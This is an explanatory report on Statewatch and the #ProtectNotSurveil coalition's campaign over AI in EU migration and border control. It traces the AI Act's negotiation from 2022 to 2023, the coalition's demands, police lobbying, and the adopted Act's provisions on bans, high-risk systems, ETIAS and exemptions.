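# Statewatch and the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition on AI in EU migration and border control

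## Statewatch, the coalition and the use of AI on migrants

#ProtectNotSurveil is a coalition of digital-rights, migrant-rights and anti-racism groups that opposes the use of artificial intelligence and other surveillance technology on migrants in the European Union. It grew out of campaigning over the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which has been in force since August 2024. Statewatch, a London research charity that follows EU policing and border policy, is a member. The coalition speaks of "people on the move", by which it means migrants, asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented people. It concedes that the term is imperfect, since some of those people have lived in the EU for years.

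### Statewatch and its methods

A small collective founded Statewatch in 1991, when governments were about to bring policing, asylum and border policy into the EU's formal structures. Statewatch described its early years in *Member in the Spotlight* (2020), a series by European Digital Rights (EDRi), the network of digital-rights groups to which it belongs. Statewatch started with a bulletin every two months. Its director, Tony Bunyan, went to every meeting of the EU's justice and interior ministers as a journalist, questioned officials there, and passed on official documents that governments had meant to keep secret.

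Statewatch's core work is still obtaining and publishing internal papers. Its *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026), for example, published a leaked negotiating text in August 2026. Statewatch also files formal requests for documents and has taken refusals to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. By 1998 it had lodged eight complaints against the Council, where national governments meet. Statewatch's *Our work* credits those complaints with a change in the Amsterdam Treaty that gave the Ombudsman the right to investigate secrecy cases. This is the organisation's own account of its influence, and the effect on the treaty is harder to establish than the complaints themselves.

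Besides publishing news, Statewatch keeps a free archive that includes more than 9,000 official EU documents from 1976 to 2000 and a record of every justice and home affairs measure from 1993 to 2019.

Statewatch mostly supplies other people with documents and analysis, whereas a lobbying group settles on a position and presses it on legislators. The difference is one of emphasis, and in the coalition's documents it shows up mainly in who drafted them. Grant-making trusts and individual donors fund Statewatch, which disclaims any "corporate view" and leaves its authors to speak for themselves. It is not neutral, however. In Statewatch's *Annual activity report 2024*, the staff called their reporting a form of opposition in itself and added that they support campaigns within the limits of charitable status. Statewatch also signs joint statements and sometimes helps to write them. For instance,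 it "supported the drafting" of a coalition paper on the EU police agency Europol, according to its *Digital and migrant rights groups call for "full rejection"*.

### From working group to coalition

The coalition grew out of a broad alliance of civil society groups that EDRi began to assemble in 2020 to influence the AI Act, before the Commission had published a draft. Sarah Chander, one of the organisers, recalled in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition* that the alliance soon needed a separate group for migration, which it called "AI migration". The group's members built on *Technological Testing Grounds*, a report on border technology that the researcher Petra Molnar had written for EDRi. They collected cases of harm, drafted amendments and lobbied together. According to Caterina Rodelli of the digital-rights organisation Access Now, they were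 still meeting ad hoc at the end of 2021, with no fixed membership. Rodelli also remembered resistance from within the digital-rights field, where some held that migration was not a digital-rights issue.

The wider alliance published its first joint recommendations, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, on 30 November 2021. Ten organisations drafted them, and Statewatch was among about a hundred others that signed. A day earlier, Statewatch had on its own revealed that interior ministries wanted to let private companies run remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) on behalf of the police. The signatories called for a ban on this technology, whoever ran it.

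Statewatch contributed more to the amendments on migration. A May 2022 post, which EDRi first published and Statewatch (2022) republished, credits the recommendations to Statewatch, Molnar, Access Now and several others.

The coalition launched its public campaign on 9 February 2023, while committees of the European Parliament were negotiating which uses of AI to ban. Access Now announced a website that it led with EDRi, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab, a research group at York University. EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2024) dates the start of the coalition to that month, but the working group behind the campaign was already drafting more than a year earlier.

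The European AI & Society Fund, which makes grants to civil society groups, interviewed the organisers after the AI Act had passed. Its list of members at that point has fourteen organisations and three academics:

- Access Now, EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis and Privacy International work on digital rights.
- PICUM, the Refugee Law Lab, the Border Violence Monitoring Network and EuroMed Rights work on migration, or on human rights around the Mediterranean.
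- The Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice and the European Network Against Racism come from anti-racism.
- Amnesty International, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and Statewatch have a broader human-rights or civil-liberties remit.
- Derya Ozkul, Jan Tobias Muehlberg and Niovi Vavoula joined as individuals.

At the time of the interview, Chloé Berthélémy of EDRi, Chander of Equinox, Rodelli of Access Now and Alyna Smith of PICUM formed the core group that steered the coalition. Statewatch was not part of that group. Equinox had not been one of the four organisations behind the website. Chander had worked for EDRi at the launch and had since become Equinox's director, which partly explains Equinox's place in the core group. By February 2025, Access Now's *Protect Not Surveil* listed only Access Now, EDRi and Equinox as co-leaders, though PICUM remained a member.

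The coalition's membership has changed slightly. EDRi's March 2024 list also included Digitalcourage, a German group missing from the Fund's list. Two further names, Hermes Center and Share Foundation, appear among the twelve members that signed a letter against the EU's 2025 deportation bill. Statewatch also signed the letter and published it as *Proposed deportation law fuels "far-right narratives" and should be withdrawn, says letter*. In November 2026 Rodelli announced the launch of Protect Not Surveil's *Digital Borders Exposed*, an online map of surveillance technologies and the EU laws that enable them. Its credits add Lafede, a Catalan federation, to the known members and do not mention Statewatch. Signatures and credits only show who took part in a particular project, so a missing name is weak evidence that a group has left the coalition.

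The coalition's purpose also widened. EDRi described a campaign to make the AI Act protect migrants and racialised people. In a submission on Frontex, the EU's border agency, #ProtectNotSurveil (2025) described its mission as challenging digital technologies "at different levels of EU policies".

### The systems in dispute

Risk-scoring tools compare what a traveller or applicant has declared with indicators that authorities associate with overstaying, crime or some other danger, and produce a flag or a score. One EU example is ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. Under the 2018 regulation that created it, a visitor fills in an online form, and the system checks the answers against police and migration databases and a set of screening rules. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If a check confirms a match, staff in a national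 office take over the file. This matching does not require machine learning, and some of what the coalition attacks as AI is simpler automation.

Emotion-recognition tools, including "lie detectors", use recordings of a person's face, voice or other bodily signals to infer what the person feels or whether they are lying. The joint statement *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*, which Statewatch signed and republished, calls the technology pseudo-scientific. This objection depends less on a view of migration policy than any of the coalition's others. If a tool cannot measure deception, no procedural safeguard will help the person being interviewed.

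In biometric identification, software turns an image of a face or fingerprint into a numerical template, compares it with every template in a database and returns the closest matches. Police do this at close range with mobile fingerprint scanners, and the signatories of the joint statement fear that officers will choose whom to scan by skin colour. Remote identification uses cameras and needs no cooperation from the people in view, who may not know they are being identified.

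Forecasting tools combine records of past arrivals with other data to estimate how many people will come, by which route and when. A government can use the estimate to prepare beds and caseworkers, or to alert a neighbouring country's coastguard so that it stops people before they arrive. The joint statement covers both uses and raises the concern that the second will lead to pushbacks, in which authorities force people back across a border without examining their claim to protection. Forecasts are not decisions about named individuals, and the Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention forecasting tools.

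Many of these tools rely on large-scale EU databases, which have a planned capacity of more than 300 million records, according to the joint statement. The Schengen Information System shares alerts on people and objects with police and border guards across Europe. The Visa Information System holds visa applications, and ETIAS will hold applications from visa-free travellers. Eurodac began as a fingerprint register for working out which country must handle an asylum claim. According to Berthélémy's summary to the Fund, the 2024 reform expands it to include the fingerprints of children as young as six, facial recognition, and a flag for people whom officials consider a security threat.

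Privacy International's September 2026 guide, *An Arsenal of Surveillance*, adds to the list social media monitoring and GPS tracking, which are used on people long after they have crossed a border.

### How the EU makes law, and how the AI Act sorts systems

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost all EU legislation. The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend the draft separately and each adopt a position. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, as Amnesty International noted, some months before the Parliament. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue to agree on a common text, which the Parliament and Council must both approve. This procedure explains much of Statewatch's usefulness to campaigners. Parliamentary committees debate largely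 in the open, but Council drafts and trilogue papers are much harder to get, and campaigners who see them late have little chance to influence the law.

The AI Act regulates AI systems more by their purpose than by how they work. Article 5 bans certain practices. An annex lists high-risk uses, including some in migration, asylum and border control. High-risk systems are legal if the developer manages risks and documents the system, a human can oversee it, and registration duties are met. Some other systems carry only a duty to inform people, and most carry no duties. Campaigners who get a tool onto the high-risk list therefore win conditions on its use, but also accept that authorities may use it.

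The groups behind the November 2021 statement argued that the draft was badly designed because it fixed each risk category in advance, although a system's danger depends on where and how an authority uses it. For example, the same forecasting software, with the same accuracy, can be used for a reception centre or an interception at sea. The Commission could later add to the high-risk list, but only under the existing headings, and it had no such power over the list of bans. Most duties fell on developers and few on the authorities that deploy the tools. The draft also exempted AI within the large-scale databases, and this exemption became one of the campaign's main targets.

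### Two views of border technology

The coalition's central premise is that technology and restrictive migration policy reinforce each other. Berthélémy told the Fund that governments wanting to control, profile and deport people turn to data-driven tools, which let them do more of it. She said migration also gives the technology industry a profitable and permissive place to test products, some of which she described as solutions "in search of a problem". Chander argued that European institutions fund this technology so generously because they treat racialised people as a security threat.

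Some evidence supports the first half of this claim. EDRi's *#ProtectNotSurveil* (2023) quoted the Border Violence Monitoring Network, which since 2017 had recorded 33 testimonies of drones being used to help find and seize people during pushbacks, affecting an estimated 1,004 people. The testimonies come from an advocacy network, and a drone with a camera does not necessarily use AI. They still support the narrower claim that authorities bring new equipment to operations that are already unlawful. The second half, about industry, is an interpretation, and the interview provides little evidence to test it.

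EU institutions describe the same tools as a matter of security and efficiency. DW's *Rights groups criticize EU plans to strengthen Frontex* (2024) reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised that year to triple Frontex's staff to 30,000 and give them "state-of-the art technology". The ETIAS regulation's stated aims are to identify security, irregular-migration and epidemic risks before a person travels, and to make border checks more effective. The regulation already includes safeguards that address some of the critics' concerns. Risk indicators may not be based on information revealing race, ethnic origin or religion. A human must examine any application with a confirmed match, and a traveller can appeal against a refusal.

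Human review and a ban on racial data partly address concerns about error and open prejudice. The coalition has a different objection, that profiling judges people "on the basis of factors outside of their control". The ETIAS regulation permits indicators based on age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. People do not choose their nationality at birth, and in practice it can serve as a proxy for ethnic origin, which the regulation rules out.

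## What the coalition demanded and how the negotiations went, 2022 to 2023

Members of the European Parliament had until 18 May 2022 to submit amendments to the AI Act, and the draft report that the two lead committees had published in April did little about migration. Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) sets out eight amendments drafted jointly by Access Now, EDRi, PICUM, Statewatch and the Migration and Technology Monitor, a project that tracks border technology. Statewatch's main contribution to the campaign on the Act was a briefing to accompany these amendments.

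### The briefing and its funding data

Kilpatrick and Jones (2022), in *A clear and present danger*, assessed how the Commission's draft would treat 25 systems that authorities were using, testing or developing, a few of them outside Europe. They judged that only six would be high-risk and that eleven would be "low risk", which meant at most a duty to inform people. The eleven were six border surveillance systems, including drones and the monitoring of Greek refugee camps, and five forecasting tools. Profiling through ETIAS and the Visa Information System would have been high-risk if the draft had not exempted the large-scale EU databases.

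The draft did not cover most of the rest. One example is the software Germany's asylum office uses to read phones and check where applicants come from. The office spent €11.2 million on it between 2017 and 2019, and in 98% of cases the data matched what the applicant had said.

In the briefing, Kilpatrick and Jones class dialect recognition as high-risk in one table and as outside the Act in another. They also put funding for a border-screening project called TRESPASS at "almost €8 billion", which must mean million, since all the projects they counted received far less than €1 billion in total.

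The briefing's best-known finding is its count of 51 projects that aimed to develop immigration or border technology and involved "some element" of AI. Kilpatrick and Jones identified them from the EU's data on security research grants from 2007 to 2020. The projects had received €341,165,865, of which private companies received 48%, research institutes 23%, universities 16% and public bodies 12%. The largest single recipient was KEMEA, a research centre under the Greek ministry responsible for the police, with almost €11.4 million.

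The total includes each project's whole grant, even if AI was a small part of the work, so it overstates what these projects spent on AI. It also excludes national budgets and EU spending on equipment purchases. Statewatch's press release, *EU has spent over €340 million on border AI technology*, went further than the briefing. According to its full headline, the Act would leave this technology unregulated, but Kilpatrick and Jones had classed some of the funded projects as high-risk, which would have brought them under the Act's main duties.

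Research grants are also poor evidence that a system was deployed. ROBORDER, a project to patrol borders with unmanned vehicles, received almost €8 million and ended in August 2021. A study for Frontex by the consultancy RAND Europe found that it still needed testing and investment. By contrast, many automated passport gates started as pilots and became permanent. The data show what EU institutions wanted to develop and whom they paid to do it. They lend some support to the coalition's claim that industry benefits from border policy, though companies received about €870,000 each time they took part in a project, which is modest for a large firm.

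### The four demands

In December 2022, with votes in the Parliament approaching, the campaigners condensed their amendments into a joint statement, Access Now's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move*. Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab drafted it. Statewatch was a supporter and one of more than 160 organisations that signed. They made four demands:

1. Ban forecasting tools when authorities use them to stop migration, automated risk assessment and profiling of migrants, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by bodily features), and remote biometric identification at borders and around detention centres.
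2. Add other biometric identification, border surveillance and all remaining migration forecasting to the high-risk list.
3. Apply the Act to AI in the large-scale EU databases.
4. Make authorities register their systems publicly and publish an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before using them, and give people ways to complain and obtain a remedy.

The copy that Statewatch published lacks the demand for impact assessments but is otherwise nearly identical.

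The Commission's draft exempted AI components of the databases that were in service by a cut-off date, unless a later change in the law significantly altered their design or purpose. The signatories objected to this as a "blanket exemption". It was slightly narrower than that, but in practice it would still have covered most of what the campaigners were worried about. The Commission had told national officials that one aim of the draft was to avoid delaying these databases.

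### The evidence for the bans

Of the four bans, the one on risk assessment had the most documented cases behind it. The campaigners objected to profiling by nationality and argued that people can neither see nor challenge the criteria. The main example was a UK Home Office tool that sorted visa applicants into red, yellow and green queues, partly by nationality. Applicants in the red queue waited longer and faced closer scrutiny. According to Foxglove, one of the two groups that challenged the tool in 2020, past refusals fed back into it and led to more refusals. The Home Office suspended it. According to the joint amendments, the Home Office itself said that the tool "entrenched racism and bias". Kilpatrick and Jones report only that the Home Office agreed to a redesign, and they take the charge of bias from Foxglove.

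Their second case came from the US, where immigration authorities changed their detention software so that it no longer recommended release. The number of detainees then rose by more than 300%. The government was also pursuing a "zero-tolerance" policy at the time, so the software probably accounts for only part of the increase. In both cases, authorities used profiling tools to carry out a discriminatory or punitive policy efficiently. Neither case is from the EU, where ETIAS was not yet running.

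The campaigners' argument that authorities would use forecasting to intercept people before they could claim asylum was more speculative. Their main example was the EU's asylum office, which had worked on a model to predict asylum applications a month ahead from events in countries of origin, border arrivals, past decisions and social media posts. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in EU bodies, stopped the social media monitoring, objecting that the office was watching people merely because they were, or might become, migrants or asylum seekers.

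This is good evidence of a privacy problem, but the model was meant to help asylum administrations prepare. Frontex's monitoring of social media for groups planning to travel to the EU's borders, which it showed to visiting members of the Parliament, came closer to the use campaigners feared. The campaigners cited reports that other technology had been used in pushbacks, but no case in which a forecast had led to one. An opinion piece in Euronews (2023), published before the Parliament's vote, described "seemingly innocuous forecasts" as a future danger. A ban that depends on a forecast's purpose would also have been hard to enforce, since the same forecast can serve several purposes.

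On remote biometric identification, the signatories described a future in which cameras scan border areas and deter people from seeking asylum. The Commission's draft banned only live identification by police in public places, with three exceptions, and did not restrict migration authorities in the same way. The strongest evidence in the joint amendments is about the handheld fingerprint scanners that British police use for immigration checks. Researchers from the Racial Justice Network and Yorkshire Resists found that, relative to population, police scanned 48 Arabic people and 14 Black people for every white North European. These scanners work at close range, so the finding supports adding them to the high-risk list but provides little support for a ban on remote identification.

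### The iBorderCtrl "lie detector"

Campaigners most often cited iBorderCtrl, a research project that received €4.5 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. Before a trip, a traveller answered questions from an animated figure on a screen. Software analysed the traveller's speech and "micro-gestures" (tiny facial movements) and calculated the probability that the person was lying. The result was to feed into a risk assessment, and a border guard would still be "involved" in the final decision. The project consortium ran trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

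According to Kilpatrick and Jones, a journalist who tried the system immediately triggered several false positives, though one person's test cannot establish an error rate. A more serious problem is that psychologists dispute whether facial movements reliably reveal emotions, let alone deception. The joint amendments add that such tools rest on Western ideas of how an honest person behaves, and that face analysis tends to work worse on darker skin. They also quote Frontex, which had supported the development of AVATAR, a similar American system, but called its performance "dubious due to the risk of algorithmic biases". This criticism is more credible because Frontex had been interested in using the system.

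Even a fairly accurate tool would flag mostly honest people, because most travellers are honest. Suppose that 1 traveller in 100 lies and that the software judges both liars and honest people correctly 80% of the time. Out of 10,000 travellers, it would flag 80 liars and 1,980 honest people. A guard can correct these errors, but would start each of those interviews having been warned that the traveller may be lying.

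The Commission's draft would have classified iBorderCtrl as high-risk and therefore legal on conditions. One condition was an "appropriate level of accuracy", which a tool that cannot detect lies ought to fail. The best argument for a ban over safeguards is that the draft set no accuracy threshold and, for this type of system, would have left the developer to check its own compliance.

The project also shows why a research grant can matter even if nobody deploys the result. The Commission described iBorderCtrl as pure research. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued the agency that managed the grant and obtained partly redacted documents. In a communications plan, the consortium discussed how to "foster" the legal reforms that deployment would need, and preferred to limit publicity because controversy might interfere. There is no sign that any border force adopted the system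 after the trials.

### Police lobbying and the Council's position

Interior ministries and police thought the Commission's draft was already too strict. At a workshop that the Slovenian presidency of the Council held in September 2021, several governments called it restrictive and out of step with "the practical needs of law enforcement". The Commission replied that the draft would have "virtually no impact on users" in that sector. Officials wanted to protect the secrecy of investigations, keep paperwork down and avoid delaying new tools. According to *Automating Authority*, a later Statewatch report (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for specific exemptions for police on 24 May 2022.

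The argument for secrecy has some force for border cameras, because a public register of which cameras at each crossing can recognise faces might help smugglers. The argument is much weaker for an asylum office's dialect software, and a confidential register open to an independent supervisor would address most of the concern.

The Council adopted many of these exemptions in its position of December 2022. It freed police and migration authorities from registering their high-risk systems in the public database, relaxed the rules on human oversight and excluded national security from the Act. It also defined "publicly accessible spaces" to leave out border areas, so a ban on face recognition in public would not apply there.

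Jones and Lanneau obtained a planning paper from February 2023 that suggests how some of this came about. Members of the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states, had lobbied on the Act. The paper, from a related body called the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, says this work "triggered important changes in the Council position on the AI Act". It lists changes on the definition of AI, the classification of systems, remote biometrics, fingerprinting and exceptions to the duty to publish.

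The Hub had reason to exaggerate the success of the lobbying because it wanted more staff and money. But this was a restricted paper for officials, many of whom knew how the negotiations had gone, and several of the changes it lists do appear in the Council's text. The paper is good evidence that police lobbied on these points and believed they had succeeded, but it does not show that the Council would have decided differently without them. Governments had raised similar objections in 2021, and Jones and Lanneau themselves give the French authorities a key role. Comparing the Board's submissions with successive Council drafts would provide much stronger evidence.

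### The Parliament's position

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It accepted much of what the coalition had demanded, but refused the two bans specific to migration.

| Demand | The Parliament's text |
|---|---|
| Ban forecasting used to stop migration | Refused, but all migration forecasting became high-risk |
| Ban risk assessment and profiling of migrants | Refused; risk assessment stayed high-risk |
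| Ban emotion recognition | Accepted for border management, policing, workplaces and education |
| Ban biometric categorisation | Accepted for sensitive characteristics |
| Ban remote biometric identification | Accepted for live use in public; police could search recordings for serious crimes with a court's permission |
| Extend the high-risk list | Accepted for biometric identification, border surveillance and forecasting |
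| Cover the large-scale EU databases | Accepted, with four years to comply |
| Transparency and redress | Largely accepted, including impact assessments, registration by public authorities and a right to complain |

Under this text iBorderCtrl would have been illegal. ETIAS profiling would have been legal but regulated, after a delay.

The coalition's reaction was mixed because the Parliament had accepted the case for supervising migration technology but not the argument that profiling migrants is discriminatory however carefully an authority does it. In the same press release, PICUM and the Border Violence Monitoring Network welcomed the decision to cover the databases and criticised the four-year wait. They regarded these systems as built on the assumption that every non-citizen is a potential threat, and on that view even a regulated database is objectionable.

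Alyna Smith of PICUM later told the European AI & Society Fund that the Parliament's position "reflected a large number of our coalition's demands". This is a more modest claim than the police paper's "triggered", and the table supports it. The match alone does not show that the coalition influenced the Parliament, and the evidence of influence varies by demand. The ban on live face recognition is weak evidence because the Parliament had already called in a 2021 resolution for a ban on biometric processing by police that leads to mass surveillance in public. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, also supported a ban.

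Forecasting and border surveillance offer better evidence of the coalition's influence on the Parliament. Neither was on the Commission's list of high-risk uses in migration. In May 2022, days before the deadline for amendments, the coalition asked for both to be added, and both were in the Parliament's text a year later. Other groups may have asked for the same things, and members of the Parliament may have thought of them independently. This is therefore not proof either, but it is about as strong as the evidence that the police influenced the Council.

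### The trilogue and the December 2023 deal

Once the three institutions began to negotiate, the campaigners spent much of their effort defending what the Parliament had adopted. In July 2023, more than 150 organisations signed a general statement drafted by thirteen groups, not including Statewatch. Statewatch republished it as *Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*, with an introduction warning that the Council had consistently favoured looser rules and more secrecy for police AI.

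The July signatories also objected to a further test that the Council and the Parliament had each added to the high-risk list. Under it, a listed system could be exempt from the duties if it did not pose a significant risk or played only a minor part in a decision. The signatories argued that developers would in effect classify their own products. The test seemed to have little to do with migration, but it could have undone much of what the longer list had gained for migrants.

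In September, a week before negotiators were due to discuss the bans, EDRi coordinated a second statement on police and migration authorities. Statewatch's *Police AI needs strict limits and controls, warn civil society organisations* lists 115 organisations and individuals as signatories, including Statewatch. An annex goes through the competing texts article by article. The signatories asked negotiators to keep the Parliament's rules on databases and to reject the Council's exemptions on registration, human oversight and national security. They also wanted border areas to count as public spaces, and they repeated the demand for the two migration bans. Neither institution had included those bans in its text, and trilogues rarely add rules missing from both texts, so by then the bans had little chance.

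The negotiators reached a political deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament gave up its ban on emotion recognition at borders, and forecasting tools came off the high-risk list. Smith called the final text "a disappointment in many ways". In a later statement published by EDRi, the coalition blamed the exemptions on pressure from member states, police and the security industry. The Clearing Board's claim only partly supports the point about the police, because it concerns the Council's position and is recorded in a paper from ten months before the deal.

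## The adopted AI Act and its implementation, 2024 to 2026

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which includes Statewatch, responded with a joint statement, *A dangerous precedent* (2024). It accepted that the law "takes positive steps in other areas" but called it weak on migration. The coalition objected most to what it saw as a separate, looser set of rules for police, migration and security authorities. Most of its criticisms match the text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), but a few go too far, and the statement omits one of the campaign's gains.

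| Demand of December 2022 | Final provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban forecasting used to stop migration | None | Refused; forecasting is not even high-risk |
| Ban risk assessment and profiling of migrants | Article 5 bans only some crime prediction; Annex III lists migration risk assessment | Refused; high-risk |
| Ban emotion recognition | Article 5 bans it at work and in education | Refused at borders; high-risk |
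| Ban biometric categorisation | Article 5 bans inferring race, religion and similar traits, with an unclear exception for police | Partly met |
| Ban remote biometric identification at borders | Article 5 bans only live use by police in public places, with exceptions | Refused; high-risk |
| Make other biometric identification and border surveillance high-risk | Annex III lists systems that detect, recognise or identify people in migration control | Largely met |
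| Cover the large-scale EU databases | Article 111 sets a deadline of 31 December 2030 for existing systems | Met, with a long delay |
| Public registration and published impact assessments | Articles 27 and 49 require both, without publication for migration uses | Half met |
| Complaints and remedies | Articles 85 and 86 give a right to complain and a limited right to an explanation | Partly met |

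### The bans

The coalition wrote that the bans "do not extend to the migration context". This is true of the uses that the campaign had tried to ban, but it is too broad as a general statement, because migration authorities, like private companies, may not use biometric data to infer someone's race or religion.

Article 5 bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, so a border force could still use a "lie detector" like iBorderCtrl. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers such systems under "polygraphs or similar tools". It applies only where other EU or national law permits the use, so the listing does not itself authorise the tool, and a court could still find that a lie detector breaches data protection law.

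Jones and Lanneau cite a comment by the European Data Protection Supervisor that the reason for this ban, an imbalance of power, applies equally to borders and asylum. This is hard to rebut, since an employee can at least look for another job, whereas someone claiming asylum has little choice but to answer the official's questions.

The ban on individual risk assessment covers predictions that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use an AI risk assessment system to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. Predicting that someone will overstay a visa is outside the ban unless overstaying counts as a crime. The Supervisor found the exclusion of administrative offences unconvincing in light of EU case law. The exclusion could also have odd results, since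 only some member states treat irregular entry as a crime.

Lawyers also disagree about biometric categorisation. The English text of the exception can be read as allowing police to label images they already hold lawfully, or as allowing them to categorise people by biometrics more generally. Jones and Lanneau point out that the Spanish text supports the wider reading. The Supervisor rejects a general exemption for police.

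The coalition is right that the Act neither bans forecasting nor lists it as high-risk. Recital 60 comes closest to addressing the coalition's concern. It is a paragraph of the preamble under which states should never use AI to get around the Refugee Convention or to infringe non-refoulement, the rule against returning people to danger. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own, and the Convention already bound the member states.

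### The high-risk list

The coalition says the list of high-risk systems leaves out "biometric identification systems, fingerprint scanners, or forecasting tools". This is clearly correct only for forecasting tools. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces the list, which opens with remote biometric identification but excludes verification systems, which only confirm that people are who they claim to be, as a passport gate does.

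The Act's migration heading has four entries:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessments of the security, irregular-migration or health risk that a person poses;
- tools that help officials to examine asylum, visa and residence applications, including the reliability of evidence;
- systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people, except for the verification of travel documents.

The fourth entry appears to cover a handheld fingerprint scanner that an immigration officer uses to search a database, if the software qualifies as AI, even though the scanner is not "remote". The same scanner might fall outside the list if police used it in an ordinary stop.

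The word "detecting" should also cover software that picks out people in footage from drones or border cameras. Campaigners had asked for border surveillance to be added to the list, but the coalition did not mention this partial success in its statement. The third entry probably also covers dialect recognition in asylum cases, whose status under the Commission's draft had been unclear.

The adopted Act kept the self-exemption that campaigners had opposed during the trilogue. A developer can declare that a listed system is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The developer must document the reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify, so the exemption is more likely to apply to tools that sort documents or transcribe interviews than to those that score travellers.

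### Secrecy, oversight and national security

The coalition said that police and migration authorities were exempt from registering high-risk systems in a public database, which would make it "impossible" for outsiders to know where they use AI. Article 49 does require registration, but in a non-public section that only the Commission and data protection supervisors can consult. The entries are also shorter, and developers need not describe the data a system uses or its operating logic. The coalition is right that the public loses access, but "impossible" is too strong, since Statewatch has learned a good deal about such systems from document requests.

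Jones and Lanneau accept that police may keep the details of particular investigations secret, but argue that the public should know what methods police have available. This distinction seems reasonable, because a traveller who knows that a country uses face recognition at its airports does not learn whom the police are looking for.

The statement also omits an exemption from Article 14, which requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before an authority acts on remote biometric identification. Police, migration and asylum authorities are exempt only where EU or national legislators have decided in law that this requirement is disproportionate. The people who would lose the second check could be detained or deported because of a false match.

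The Act also excludes national security, which the coalition called "in essence a blanket exemption" that governments could in theory use in any migration matter. The text is narrower than that, because it excludes systems only in so far as authorities use them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A face recognition system used for both intelligence work and ordinary border checks should therefore remain under the Act.

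The academic Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* that case law and other legislation may limit the exclusion further, and that national security is hard to separate from public security. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) were more pessimistic in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, and described many security uses of AI as largely unregulated. Both views can be right, because courts may well reject an attempt to label ordinary migration control as national security, but only if someone finds out about the system and sues.

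The coalition is correct that the Act does not stop European companies from selling banned systems to governments outside the EU. The bans apply only to selling, deploying and using a system in the EU. Separate EU export controls require a licence for some surveillance technology, but they do not copy the Act's list of bans. Jones and Lanneau describe a related gap. The Act exempts foreign authorities and international organisations that cooperate with European police, if they provide "adequate safeguards". European police could send data to Interpol, which is building an analysis platform called INSIGHT, and use results from methods that the Act would not allow in the EU.

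The Act also does not apply to research and development before a system enters service, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. The Border Violence Monitoring Network has documented EU-funded projects in Greece, including drone flights and trials of sensors that work through foliage near the Evros border. Whether a supervisor has to approve such a trial could depend on how an authority classifies it.

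### ETIAS screening under the Act

The screening of ETIAS travel applications shows how these rules combine. This screening may not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. If officials choose the indicators and the software only looks for matches, the Act may not apply. It probably would apply if a model learned the indicators from past cases. Jones and Lanneau treat ETIAS as covered, and the rest of this example follows that assumption.

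The bans would rarely affect ETIAS, because predicting irregular migration or disease is not predicting crime. An indicator of "security" risk comes closer to what they prohibit, at least if it is meant to identify future offenders solely from their profile.

Annex III, by contrast, describes ETIAS almost word for word, listing assessments of the security, irregular-migration or health risk posed by someone who intends to enter the EU. The developer cannot claim the self-exemption because the system profiles people. The developer would have to manage risks, document the system and design it for human oversight. It would check its own compliance, without outside certification. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU agencies involved, and national data protection authorities oversee national offices.

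These duties would apply late to AI components of the large-scale EU databases. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, components that enter service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. Those that enter service later get no extra time under this rule. The coalition's "until 2030" is accurate, but Jones and Lanneau's summary, "a total exemption from the law until 2030", is wrong because the Act's bans have applied to these databases since 2 February 2025. Official evaluations of each database must also take the Act's requirements into account before the 2030 deadline.

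If ETIAS flags an applicant in Brazil and a national office refuses the application, the applicant may have no right to an explanation, because the Act covers "affected persons that are located in the Union". Jones and Lanneau draw this conclusion about people abroad, and also conclude that they enjoy none of the Act's protections. The latter goes too far, because the developer and the authority still have duties of risk management and human oversight, which benefit everyone the system screens.

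The applicant could also appeal under the ETIAS regulation and rely on data protection law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In a judgment on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice warned that opaque AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a result. It held that people must be able to understand the criteria well enough to decide whether to challenge them. That reasoning could help an ETIAS applicant long before 2030.

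### What *Automating Authority* added

Much of this legal analysis comes from *Automating Authority*, which Statewatch published in April 2025. It is Statewatch's own work, although Jones and Lanneau thank two people from the coalition, Caterina Rodelli and Niovi Vavoula. It also draws on internal EU documents, and Statewatch announced in *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* that the full set would go online.

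Jones and Lanneau use "security AI" for AI in policing, border control, immigration, asylum and criminal justice. Their findings cover several EU agencies:

- eu-LISA, which runs the large-scale databases, is building tools to profile travellers. It also considered a "centre of excellence" for security AI, designed by the consultancy Deloitte, but appears to have dropped the plan.
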